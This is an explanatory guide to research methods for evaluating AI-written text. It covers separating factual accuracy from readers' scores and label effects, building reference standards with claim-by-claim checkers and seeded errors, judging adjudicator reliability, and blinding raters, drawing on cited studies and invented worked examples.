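# Separating perceived quality from factual accuracy when evaluating AI-written text

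## What has to be kept apart: accuracy, perceived quality and attitude to the author

Much of what researchers know about the quality of AI-written text comes from asking readers to score it. Researchers ask readers to rate texts from a language model (software trained on large amounts of writing that composes new text on request) and comparable texts written by people. Readers score both for quality, trustworthiness or accuracy, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compare the averages. The method is cheap and works for medical advice as well as football reports.

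Scores that don't separate accuracy, perceived quality and attitude to the author are hard to interpret. If AI texts score lower, they may contain more mistakes, or they may be just as correct but duller, longer or oddly formal. Readers may also have marked them down just for being labelled "written by AI". A higher score is no easier to explain, because fluent prose can raise scores even when the facts in it are wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians scored answers to patients' questions for accuracy. Those who could see the source scored the AI answers below the doctors' answers, while a separate group who could not see it showed no clear difference between the two.

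### The terms

The source of a text is who or what wrote it. The label is what researchers tell the reader about who wrote it, truthfully or not. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, but its definition of the label, "what we made participants believe about the source", also includes belief. Readers don't always believe what they are told. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments in comments, some participants suspected that AI was behind comments labelled as human because the writing looked too polished, and others thought comments labelled as AI were written by humans because they contained typos. We therefore need a third term, the believed source, for who the reader thinks wrote the text, whether or not there was a label.

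Factual accuracy is how far the claims in a text agree with a reference standard, a record of the correct facts established independently of the readers being studied. For a match report, the standard might be the official result sheet. Perceived quality is any score a reader gives the text, including one on a scale labelled "accuracy".

Readers' "accuracy" scores belong under perceived quality when the readers have no reference standard to check the text against. They judge from general knowledge, how confident the text sounds, and their opinion of the author. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), participants read a news article about a proposed public policy and rated the accuracy of its information. A random half also saw a notice at the end of the page saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The notice did not change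 the article's claims, so any difference in scores between the halves comes from the notice, and scores that can change in this way do not measure the claims themselves.

Researchers often combine readers' ratings of accuracy with other ratings. In *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016) averaged "accurate" with "trustworthy", "fair" and "reliable" into one credibility score. Readers who fill in the scale from *Measuring message credibility* rate how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a news story. Both are sensible ways to record how a story comes across, but it is a mistake to quote the resulting scores as findings about errors. Graefe and colleagues themselves warn that perceived quality need not match objectively measured quality.

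*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) points out that two experiments can report results for the same criterion, such as "fluency", without evaluating the same thing. A checklist in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) therefore has researchers state which property each measure is for. NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by computer. On *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how an evaluation was run, researchers mark a criterion as "correctness" if they can say in general what would make any output fully right, or as "goodness" if they can only say which of two outputs is better. Factual accuracy belongs under correctness, but if a reader scores it by feel, the score still records an impression.

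### Two effects inside one score

The source effect is the difference in scores between AI-written and human-written texts that carry the same label or no label. The label effect is the difference in scores that a label causes when the text stays the same.

An invented example shows how the two combine. People wrote half the texts and a language model wrote the other half. Some readers see each text labelled as human-written and others see it labelled as AI-written, so half the labels are false. The figures are mean scores out of 5.

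| | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| AI-written text | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| Source effect | +0.3 | +0.3 | |

Under either label the AI texts score 0.3 higher. Either kind of text loses 0.4 when it carries the AI label.

Now take a study that uses only true labels. Its readers see human texts labelled as human (3.8) and AI texts labelled as AI (3.7), and its authors report that AI is behind by 0.1. The figure is right, and it conceals two larger differences that pull in opposite directions. To see them, go from one cell to the other by way of the AI text with a human label:

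3.7 − 3.8 = (4.1 − 3.8) + (3.7 − 4.1) = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

Only the text changes in the first bracket, and only the label changes in the second. An openly labelled comparison always gives the sum of the two, and nobody can recover the parts from it. The result would also be −0.1 if the AI texts were 0.1 worse and readers did not care who wrote them, or if the AI texts were 0.5 worse and readers favoured AI by 0.4. In both of those cases, an editor who wanted better scores would have to improve the writing, whereas in the original example the writing is already better and the byline lowers the score.

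In this example, the AI label lowers the scores of both kinds of text by the same amount. Real data can be less tidy. Kim, Lee and Park pooled 31 studies of news and found a larger penalty on articles that people had actually written. Suppose the AI text with the AI label had scored 3.9 instead of 3.7. The label effect would then be −0.4 for human texts and −0.2 for AI texts, and the source effect would be +0.3 under the human label and +0.5 under the AI label. The open comparison, now +0.1, would still equal the average source effect (+0.4) plus the average label effect (−0.3). But the label effect is not −0.3 for either kind of text, which is a good reason to publish all four means.

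The label effect also doesn't exactly measure readers' attitude to the author, because that attitude depends on who they believe wrote the text. Suppose readers who think a text is AI-written rate it 0.8 lower, but only half of those who see the AI label believe it. The label effect is then −0.4, half the effect of the belief. Attitude can also change the source effect, even when no text is labelled. Suppose a quarter of readers recognise the AI texts and rate them 0.8 lower, while nobody mistakes a human text for an AI one. If the AI texts would have led by 0.3 because of their wording, that lead shrinks to 0.1.

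### Why the source effect is still not accuracy

Nobody in the example has checked any facts yet. Suppose each text contains 20 checkable claims and fact-checkers compare them with the reference standard. They find an average of 1 false claim in each human-written text and 4 in each AI-written text, so 95% of the claims in the human-written texts are correct, compared with 80% in the AI-written texts. The percentages are the same under either label, because changing the label does not change the claims.

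With the label held fixed, readers now rate the AI texts 0.3 higher, even though those texts contain four times as many false claims. Clear structure and a confident tone could produce this difference even if no reader noticed the errors. Renaming the scale "accuracy" would not help, because the 4.1 would still be an average of readers' impressions. Hiding the source removes the influence of the author's reputation from the comparison, but it doesn't help readers tell which claims are true.

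The open comparison is especially easy to misread because it agrees with the fact-check only by coincidence. The AI texts score 0.1 lower and also contain more false claims, so a hurried reader may take the score gap as a rough measure of accuracy. If the error counts were swapped, with 4 false claims in the human texts and 1 in the AI texts, all four mean scores could stay the same.

### The order of work

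A study that is to keep accuracy, perceived quality and attitude apart needs several steps, and the order matters.

1. Fix the standard. Someone other than the raters decides what is correct before the rating starts, so that the raters' verdicts cannot leak into the record they will later be checked against.
2. Hide the source from the raters, which researchers call blinding. Bylines have to go, and so does anything else that gives the author away.
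3. Test the hiding. In a guess test, raters say who they think wrote each text. If they are often right, the supposedly blind scores contain some attitude to the author.
4. Vary the label at random over the same texts, and include a manipulation check, a question that shows whether participants noticed the label and believed it.
5. Cross the label with correctness. Each label appears on correct and on incorrect versions of a text. This is a crossed design, one in which every level of one factor meets every level of the other, and it lets researchers see whether a label changes how well readers tell right from wrong or only how willing they are to believe anything.
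6. Analyse the scores, and report factual accuracy, the source effect and the label effect as separate results.

The standard for accuracy comes first because every later step depends on it, and it can pick up the same biases as a score. The study by Shekar and colleagues ran in roughly this order: physicians graded the AI answers, one group of lay readers guessed who had written each answer, a second group rated answers without labels, and a third rated them under randomly assigned labels. But the physicians knew they were grading AI answers, so any prejudice they had about AI could have biased the standard before the lay readers saw the answers.

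### Which design answers which question

Few studies carry out all six steps, and many do not need to, as long as the design fits the question. News researchers met the problem early, when publishers began to run computer-written match reports and company results. Graefe and colleagues classified earlier experiments by the actual and declared source of the articles. In 2014, Clerwall gave students a report of an American football game, written either by a journalist or by a computer, with no byline. That design can show only a source effect. The same year, van der Kaa and Krahmer used only computer-written articles and changed the byline, so any effect they found had to come from the label. Graefe and colleagues then tested all four combinations, with human and computer articles under true and false bylines.

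Studies in newer fields still often vary either the material or its label, but not both. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, describe one line of research on AI-generated faces that varies the picture without controlling what viewers believe about its origin, and another that varies the label on a single set of real photographs. They therefore crossed the two factors, picture and label, in their own study. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, recommend using unlabelled text that an AI has actually altered to measure what the AI does to a text, and labelled text to measure how disclosure affects readers.

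| Question | Comparison that answers it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text correct? | Claims against the reference standard, without reader scores | Whether readers notice the errors, or like the text |
| Do readers prefer what is on the page? | AI and human texts without labels, or all under one label | Whether the preferred text is correct |
| Does the stated origin change readers' verdict? | The same text under labels assigned at random | Whether AI and human texts differ in quality |
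| Does an AI label cost both kinds of text the same? | AI and human texts, each under both labels | Whether either is correct, unless someone checks |
| Do readers score correct text above incorrect text, and does a label alter that? | Correct and incorrect versions, each under every label | How often AI makes such errors in practice |
| How will readers receive the text with its true byline? | Human text labelled human against AI text labelled AI | How much of the gap is text and how much is label |

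The openly labelled comparison is useful to a publisher who plans to print honest bylines and is choosing between a journalist and a program. That publisher needs to know how readers will rate each, including the effect of its reputation, so the −0.1 in the example is the right number to use. Graefe and colleagues gave this need as a reason for including the two correctly labelled cells. Neither the −0.1 nor the +0.3 would help a hospital decide whether a model's leaflets are safe to hand out.

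## Establishing what is correct before anyone rates the text

To check whether a model's leaflets are safe, a hospital needs a reference standard to compare them with. Researchers build such standards in four main ways, which they often combine.

| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | Checking the answer key | Most of what a longer text contains |
| Checking a text claim by claim | Searches, and a person or model to judge each claim | True claims for which the search turns up no evidence |
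| Expert adjudication | Specialists' hours | Errors that experts overlook and biases they share |
| Seeded errors | Careful editing, and a check of the original text | How often the author makes such errors unprompted |

### Questions with known answers

The standard that takes the least work is a set of questions that somebody has already answered. TruthfulQA, for instance, has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. A grader compares each new answer with the stored one and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

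Answer keys can contain mistakes. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, checked the key for 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had apparently failed, and found two that the model had answered correctly. That is under 2%, but errors in the key are likely to be more common in samples like this one, where a capable model disagrees with the key.

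Graders add their own errors when answers are free text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had one language model grade the TruthfulQA answers and a second regrade them, and up to a third of the marks changed. Refusals also complicate accuracy scores. On 1,000 short factual questions, the small open model in their study got 3.4% right, declined 81.2%, and was right on 18.1% of those it attempted. One training method raised accuracy on attempted questions to 21.5%, but only because the model declined more often, and the share of all questions answered correctly slipped to 3.2%. A study should therefore publish all three figures.

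Known answers are of little use for a leaflet or a news report, because nobody has stored an answer for most of its sentences.

### Checking a text claim by claim

For longer texts, researchers check one claim at a time. Two automated methods made this common: FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, and SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. A person with a search engine can follow the same procedure. Here it is on an invented match report:

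*Northfield beat Easton 3–1 on Saturday in front of 4,200 spectators. Their captain, Ana Ruiz, scored twice. It was a thrilling afternoon.*

1. Split the text into claims that each state one thing. The first sentence contains four: Northfield beat Easton, the score was 3–1, the teams played on Saturday, and 4,200 people watched. The second contains two, that Ruiz is the captain and that she scored twice. The third contains one.
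2. Make each claim self-contained. "Their captain" becomes "Northfield's captain", so that someone who sees only this claim can look it up.
3. Discard opinion. Nobody can check "thrilling", which leaves six claims.
4. Search for evidence on each claim. For this report, the checker uses the official result sheet and the club's website.
5. Give a verdict: supported, contradicted, or not supported because the search found nothing either way.

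The result sheet confirms the winner, the score, the day and Ruiz's two goals, but lists the attendance as 2,400. The website confirms that Ruiz is captain. Five claims are supported and one is contradicted.

share correct = supported claims ÷ all checkable claims = 5 ÷ 6 = 83%

Researchers usually call this figure factual precision. It doesn't count omissions, so a report that consisted only of the words "Northfield won" would score 100%. A second figure, usually called recall, measures how many of the important facts the report includes.

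coverage = listed facts that the text states ÷ all listed facts

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes a program that compiles the list of facts automatically. It retrieves documents on the question, extracts the facts in them and merges duplicates. A model judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, and again for how central it is to the topic. The program rescales each rating to between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then combines the two into a weight. If the weight is their simple average, a fact with ratings of 5 and 3 gets (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

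weighted coverage = weights of the stated facts ÷ weights of all listed facts

To see what length does to these figures, add two sentences to the match report:

*Lena Holt added the third goal in the 80th minute, and the referee sent off an Easton defender after 60 minutes. The win put Northfield top of the league for the first time since 2011.*

They contain six more claims. Holt's goal, the sending-off and the league position are right. Both times and the year are wrong.

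| Fact a report should include | Weight | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield won | 1 | yes | yes |
| The score was 3–1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Ruiz scored twice | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| The win put Northfield top | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Holt scored the third goal | 0.5 | no | yes |
| An Easton player was sent off | 0.5 | no | yes |
| The match was on Saturday | 0.25 | yes | yes |
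| The name of Easton's scorer | 0.25 | no | no |
| **Coverage** | | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| **Weighted coverage** | 5 in total | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4.75 of 5 (95%) |
| **Share correct** | | 5 of 6 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The longer version omits less but contains four false claims instead of one. Researchers sometimes combine the share correct and the coverage into a single figure called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 0.63 for the short version and 0.76 for the long one. A sports editor might accept that ranking, but a hospital comparing leaflets on drug doses should not, so it is better to report the share correct and the coverage separately, along with the number of claims.

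Real texts show a milder version of the same pattern. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. In texts about subjects other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. They first suspected that one error leads to another, so they planted a false statement in the opening sentence and let the model continue, but the rest of the biography was no less accurate than usual. Their best explanation is that the model runs out of facts it has learned well and turns to ones it has learned less well.

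Longer texts do not always cover many more facts. On one set of prompts, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8 claims for every fact on the list and GPT-4o-mini made about 5. Gemini covered 44.4% of the facts and GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6%, but evidence supported only 28.6% of Gemini's claims, compared with 38.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. A comparison of AI and human texts should therefore keep length roughly equal, regardless of any effect length has on raters.

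Often nobody can write a complete list of the facts a text should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that SAFE's developers avoided the need for one by setting K, the number of true claims a reader would want.

coverage at K = supported claims ÷ K, with a maximum of 100%

With K set at 8, the short match report gets 63% and the long one gets 100%, although Easton's scorer is still missing. Eight true but irrelevant claims, such as details of the stadium car park, would also get 100%. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers they scored. When they removed these claims, the share of correct claims fell by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for answers to general requests. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models, and changing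 the group moved F1 by more than 0.1 for the same texts.

### How often automated checkers are wrong

FActScore compares each claim with a single Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore counted the claim as an error because Flaherty's page does not mention the director, even though the film's own page confirms it. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, then searches Google, by default five times per claim. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for whatever is left.

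To compare the three methods, the researchers had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims and took the majority verdict as correct. FActScore matched it on 70% of claims, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%. Checking one biography cost about 2 cents with FActScore, 49 cents with SAFE and 7 cents with BAFE, and SAFE took nearly half an hour. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with paid crowd workers on only 72% of claims in its original test. But SAFE was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements, so much of the disagreement came from the crowd workers' mistakes.

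Later checkers are mostly designed to select claims better or work more efficiently. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors: VeriFastScore, which extracts and checks all claims in roughly one pass of a trained model, and FaStFact, which skips the search when the model is already confident.

The most useful error figures for VeriScore come from Amatya and colleagues, two of whom labelled 300 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted as supported but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates hold and it accepts 60 claims out of 100, about 58 of the accepted claims and 14 of the rejected ones are really supported. VeriScore would report 60%, but the true figure would be about 72%. A study can correct much of this error by having people recheck only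 the rejected claims.

VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support, so the choice of evidence matters. When the same researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share correct fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. Figures from different checkers can differ even more. For biographies by the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, Amatya and colleagues report 35% of claims supported and Jafari and colleagues report 8%. The two teams used different lists of people and different evidence, and neither figure means that the remaining claims are false. "Not supported" was the largest category for every model that Jafari and colleagues tested, well ahead of "contradicted". A reference standard for a study of readers should keep those two verdicts separate, because a reader who believes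 an unsupported claim may be right.

Splitting causes fewer problems than searching. For *VetScore* (2026), a checker of answers about animal health, researchers inspected 120 split passages and found faults in 11, most of them minor. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 1 of 410 claims misstated the original text and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences. However, in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two runs on the same text produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. An incomplete split can also hide an error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes programs that accept a compound statement because the evidence supports part of it. For example, a program might accept "Northfield won 3–1 in front of 4,200 spectators" because the evidence confirms the score.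 But smaller pieces help only if each has its own evidence. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting can make the overall verdict worse when the verdicts on the pieces are unreliable.

SAFE and VeriScore do much worse on specialist text. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on claims from AI-written research reports, where the evidence is often spread over several papers. SAFE was right on 55.9% of claims and VeriScore on 52.5%, little better than chance. SAFE accepted only 41% of the claims that were supported. The team's own checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83.4% accuracy at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with a newer model. Error rates like these are specific to the checker, the model it runs and the kind of text, so anyone who uses a checker to build a standard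 should check its verdicts by hand on a sample of their own material.

### Expert adjudication

Huang and colleagues measured how well specialists check facts by recruiting PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The team had planted errors in most of these and confirmed the rest against their cited sources. The specialists knew that there were tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

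The specialists, who were working in their own subject and had time to look things up, judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8%. Since 120 of the claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes, of which at most 23 could have been rejections of true claims, so they accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, more than a quarter.

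The experts did much better in later rounds, when they saw a checking program's verdict and evidence and decided whether its case was stronger than their own. After three of these rounds, with a better program each time, they had 130 of the 143 claims right (90.9%). They did not just copy the program. When it was wrong in the first of these rounds, they overruled it on 19 claims and gave in on 4. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims a second, third and fourth time. The work took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes each.

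If adjudicators use a model, the standard may pick up the model's tendencies. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of their verdicts. It also seems wise not to check AI-written text with a checker built on the model that wrote it. Findeis and colleagues gave model judges pairs of computer programs, one correct and one a failed attempt by GPT-4. Judges that could not run the code chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. They suggest one possible reason is that the judges, most of them GPT-4-type models, preferred text like their own.

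Even without a hidden test, a study can report how often its adjudicators agree. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims and agreed on 73% of them. Where they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. A model agreed with each student slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. The researchers take this as support for using the model as a judge, but agreement with students who disagreed on 27% of the claims is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

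A raw percentage can look better than it is, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' study agreed on 78% of claims, with a kappa of 0.50. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56%, since (78 − 56) ÷ (100 − 56) = 0.5. The three people who checked biographies for Zhao and colleagues reached 0.77 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. A good standard needs high agreement, but agreement does not prove that the standard is right, because adjudicators who share a blind spot will make the same errors.

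### Seeded errors

Researchers can avoid most of this trouble by planting the errors themselves. They take a text they have already checked, change one to three names, dates or numbers, and record the changes. A second person confirms that each change has made a true statement false. Nobody has to prove every other claim in the literature right or wrong, which is why Huang and colleagues could plant so many test errors.

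Raters then mark anything they think is wrong, and the researchers count:

catch rate = seeded errors marked ÷ seeded errors shown

false alarm rate = correct claims marked ÷ correct claims shown

Imagine that 40 raters each read one text with 2 seeded errors and 10 correct claims. They mark 44 of the 80 errors, a catch rate of 55%, and 30 of the 400 correct claims, a false alarm rate of 7.5%. The second figure is essential, because a rater who marked every sentence would catch every error. (The 80 errors come in pairs from the same texts, which the analysis has to allow for.)

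Findeis and colleagues built a well-documented set of this kind from LongFact, a collection of prompts that call for long factual answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 100 prompts, with most answers about five sentences long. They then put one to three wrong names, dates or numbers into one answer of each pair by hand, trying not to change its style, and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the tower has eight storeys in one answer, which is correct, and nine in the other.

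Three annotators without specialist knowledge chose the answer they preferred in each pair or called a tie. They called a tie in 18% of their judgements, and in the rest they preferred the answer known to be more accurate 76.83% of the time. Quoting that figure alone overstates their reliability, because across all judgements they picked the more accurate answer about 63% of the time and the one with seeded errors about 19% of the time.

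For comparison, GPT-4o agreed with the known answer 63% of the time when given a simple instruction to pick the better text, and 81% when it could check facts on the web. With longer instructions, it reached 78% without the web. The method of judging mattered more here than whether the judge was a person.

A preference also doesn't reliably show whether an annotator noticed an error. An annotator may spot a wrong date and still prefer that text, or may pick the accurate one because it reads better. Asking raters to mark the errors would show which ones they noticed. The unaltered answers were also only probably more accurate, since the researchers corrected the mistakes they noticed but did not check every claim. A stricter study would check both texts with the claim-by-claim procedure before anyone rated them.

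Seeded errors measure how well readers catch mistakes, not how often a model makes them. They may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Huang and colleagues reduced that risk by first studying how research reports fail, then imitating those failures by citing the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, and stretching findings beyond the group that the original study covered. For a leaflet, realistic errors include a wrong dose and a missing warning. Altering only names and numbers would not test whether readers notice the missing warning.

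### When the experts know who wrote the text

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) shows how a reference standard can go wrong even with well-qualified adjudicators. The AI answers came from GPT-3, so the study is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but its design is still worth close attention.

The researchers took 150 patients' questions, with doctors' replies, from the online service HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians, who knew that they were grading AI, judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing Yes (3 points), Maybe (2) or No (1). Answers that scored at least 10 out of 12 points counted as high accuracy (56%), and the rest counted as low accuracy (44%).

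Lay readers then took part in three experiments. Each person saw 10 answers drawn from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

In the first experiment, 98 readers guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, depending on the type of answer, which is about chance. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

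In the second, 96 readers rated answers without knowing the source.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored clearly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures. Low-accuracy AI answers also scored higher than the doctors', but that difference could be due to chance, as could all the differences in willingness to follow the advice. Still, readers accepted most of the answers that physicians had doubted.

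The third experiment, with 100 new readers, added a randomly chosen label of "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". Labels made little difference to most ratings, but readers trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled "Doctor" than with either other label. This effect did not appear for low-accuracy answers.

All these comparisons between high and low accuracy depend on the four physicians' grades, and the researchers tested the physicians too. Three of the four also graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and six other physicians graded the same material without knowing it. Only those who knew the source scored the AI answers clearly below the doctors', and they did so for strength and completeness as well as accuracy. If knowing the source explains the gap, the original accuracy grades may reflect a prejudice against AI. A study that used those grades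 to test whether lay people are biased about AI would then be comparing lay people's bias with the physicians'.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Different physicians sat on the two panels, so one panel may have been stricter. The three who knew the source also graded the AI answers before the doctors' answers, and their standards may have shifted in between. The researchers could have ruled out both explanations by giving the same physicians a mixture of AI and doctors' answers and randomly varying whether they saw the source.

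Even if a biased standard had mislabeled a third of the low-accuracy answers that were really sound, the worry about overtrust would remain. If readers accepted those sound answers at the same 95% rate as the high-accuracy answers, they must still have accepted 83% of the unsound ones to reach 87% overall. The comparison with the doctors is weaker, because the researchers did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy before showing them to readers. Nobody can tell from the 81% whether readers undervalued good medical advice or noticed bad advice.

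The cutoff between high and low accuracy is also a problem. An answer with one Yes and three Maybes scored 9 and went into the low-accuracy group, so that label can mean physicians had doubts, even if none of them found a false statement. One more Yes in place of a Maybe would have moved the answer to the high-accuracy group. Having only four graders therefore matters for answers near the cutoff, where a single vote decides the category. Shekar and colleagues acknowledged the small number but thought it mattered little because they reduced the scores to two categories. Their rule is also unclear about three Yes votes and one No, which add up to 10, enough for the high-accuracy group, even though the written description excludes any answer with a No from that group.

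### Rules for adjudicators

These cases suggest some working rules for the people who set the standard.

- Hide the source from them, as carefully as from the readers, and mix AI-written and human-written texts in one random order. Every text goes through the same check, including those by doctors or journalists.
- Give them sources to check against, and have them record the passage behind each verdict. Allow "cannot tell" as an answer, separate from "false".
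- Keep them apart from the readers, and have them finish before the ratings begin.
- Write down the scoring rule and any cutoff before the first verdict, and try the rule on awkward combinations of votes.
- Slip in some claims with known answers, both true and false, and publish the adjudicators' score on each kind.
- Have at least two people judge every claim independently. Report their percentage agreement and kappa from before any discussion, then let a third person, who also does not know the source, settle the disagreements.

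## Hiding the source from the raters

A rater who knows who wrote a text may let their opinion of the author affect the score. Similarly, a surgeon in a clinical trial who believes in a new dressing may judge a half-healed wound to be healed, so many trials keep assessors from knowing which patients had the new treatment. Medical researchers have measured how much difference this blinding makes.

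### Evidence from clinical trials

In a few trials, two assessors judged the same patients, and only one knew who had received which treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The assessors made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed.

They compared the assessors by means of odds ratios. The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes, and the odds ratio is the odds under the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group. The lower it is, the better the treatment looks. Here is an invented trial:

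| | Failures, new treatment | Failures, control | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessor | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 0.67 |
| Unblinded assessor | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 0.43 |

The unblinded assessor's figure is 0.43 ÷ 0.67 = 0.64 times the blinded assessor's, or 36% lower. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found the same average exaggeration in the real trials, although their data are compatible with anything from 4% to 57%.

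In the invented trial, the two assessors disagree about only 10 of the 200 patients. Assessors in real trials disagreed more often, typically about 22% of patients, but many of these disagreements cancelled out. In a typical trial, changing the unblinded verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the bias. So blinded and unblinded raters of AI text can agree most of the time even if the unblinded raters are biased.

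Scores on a scale, which most studies of AI text use, show a similar bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, reports that such outcomes are exaggerated by 0.23 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 1 point on a five-point scale, the bias is about a quarter of a point, as large as many of the differences text studies report.

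The much larger MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), then compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. It found almost no difference, which the researchers had not expected. Among 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio of the two groups' estimated treatment effects was 1.01, where 1 means no difference.

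Both results can hold because the comparisons differ. When two assessors judge the same patients, little differs except what the assessors know, whereas trials with and without blinding can differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, for example, that trials run under everyday conditions may use blinding less often and also find smaller benefits, because patients follow the treatment less strictly. Optimistic assessors could then inflate those smaller benefits to match the blinded trials, and the comparison would show no difference. Some assessors in "blinded" trials may also have worked out which treatment each patient received. The comparison between trials is also too imprecise to rule out an average exaggeration of 14%.

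The 36% figure may not be typical, because trials with two sets of assessors are rare and researchers may have added the second set precisely where they feared bias. Results also varied greatly between trials, and in 6 of the 21 the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. Still, same-patient comparisons deserve more weight than comparisons between trials on whether knowing the treatment changes an assessor's verdict. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rates the same-patient evidence as moderately certain and the between-trial evidence as less certain. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

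Neither body of evidence predicts whether a rater will favor AI text or mark it down. Trial assessors usually hope that the new treatment works, whereas a rater may admire AI or resent it. If a panel includes both kinds of rater, their biases could cancel in the average but still add noise to every score.

### Preparing the texts

Hiding a text's source from raters is much easier than blinding a surgical trial, but it can go wrong in more ways. The steps below are in order.

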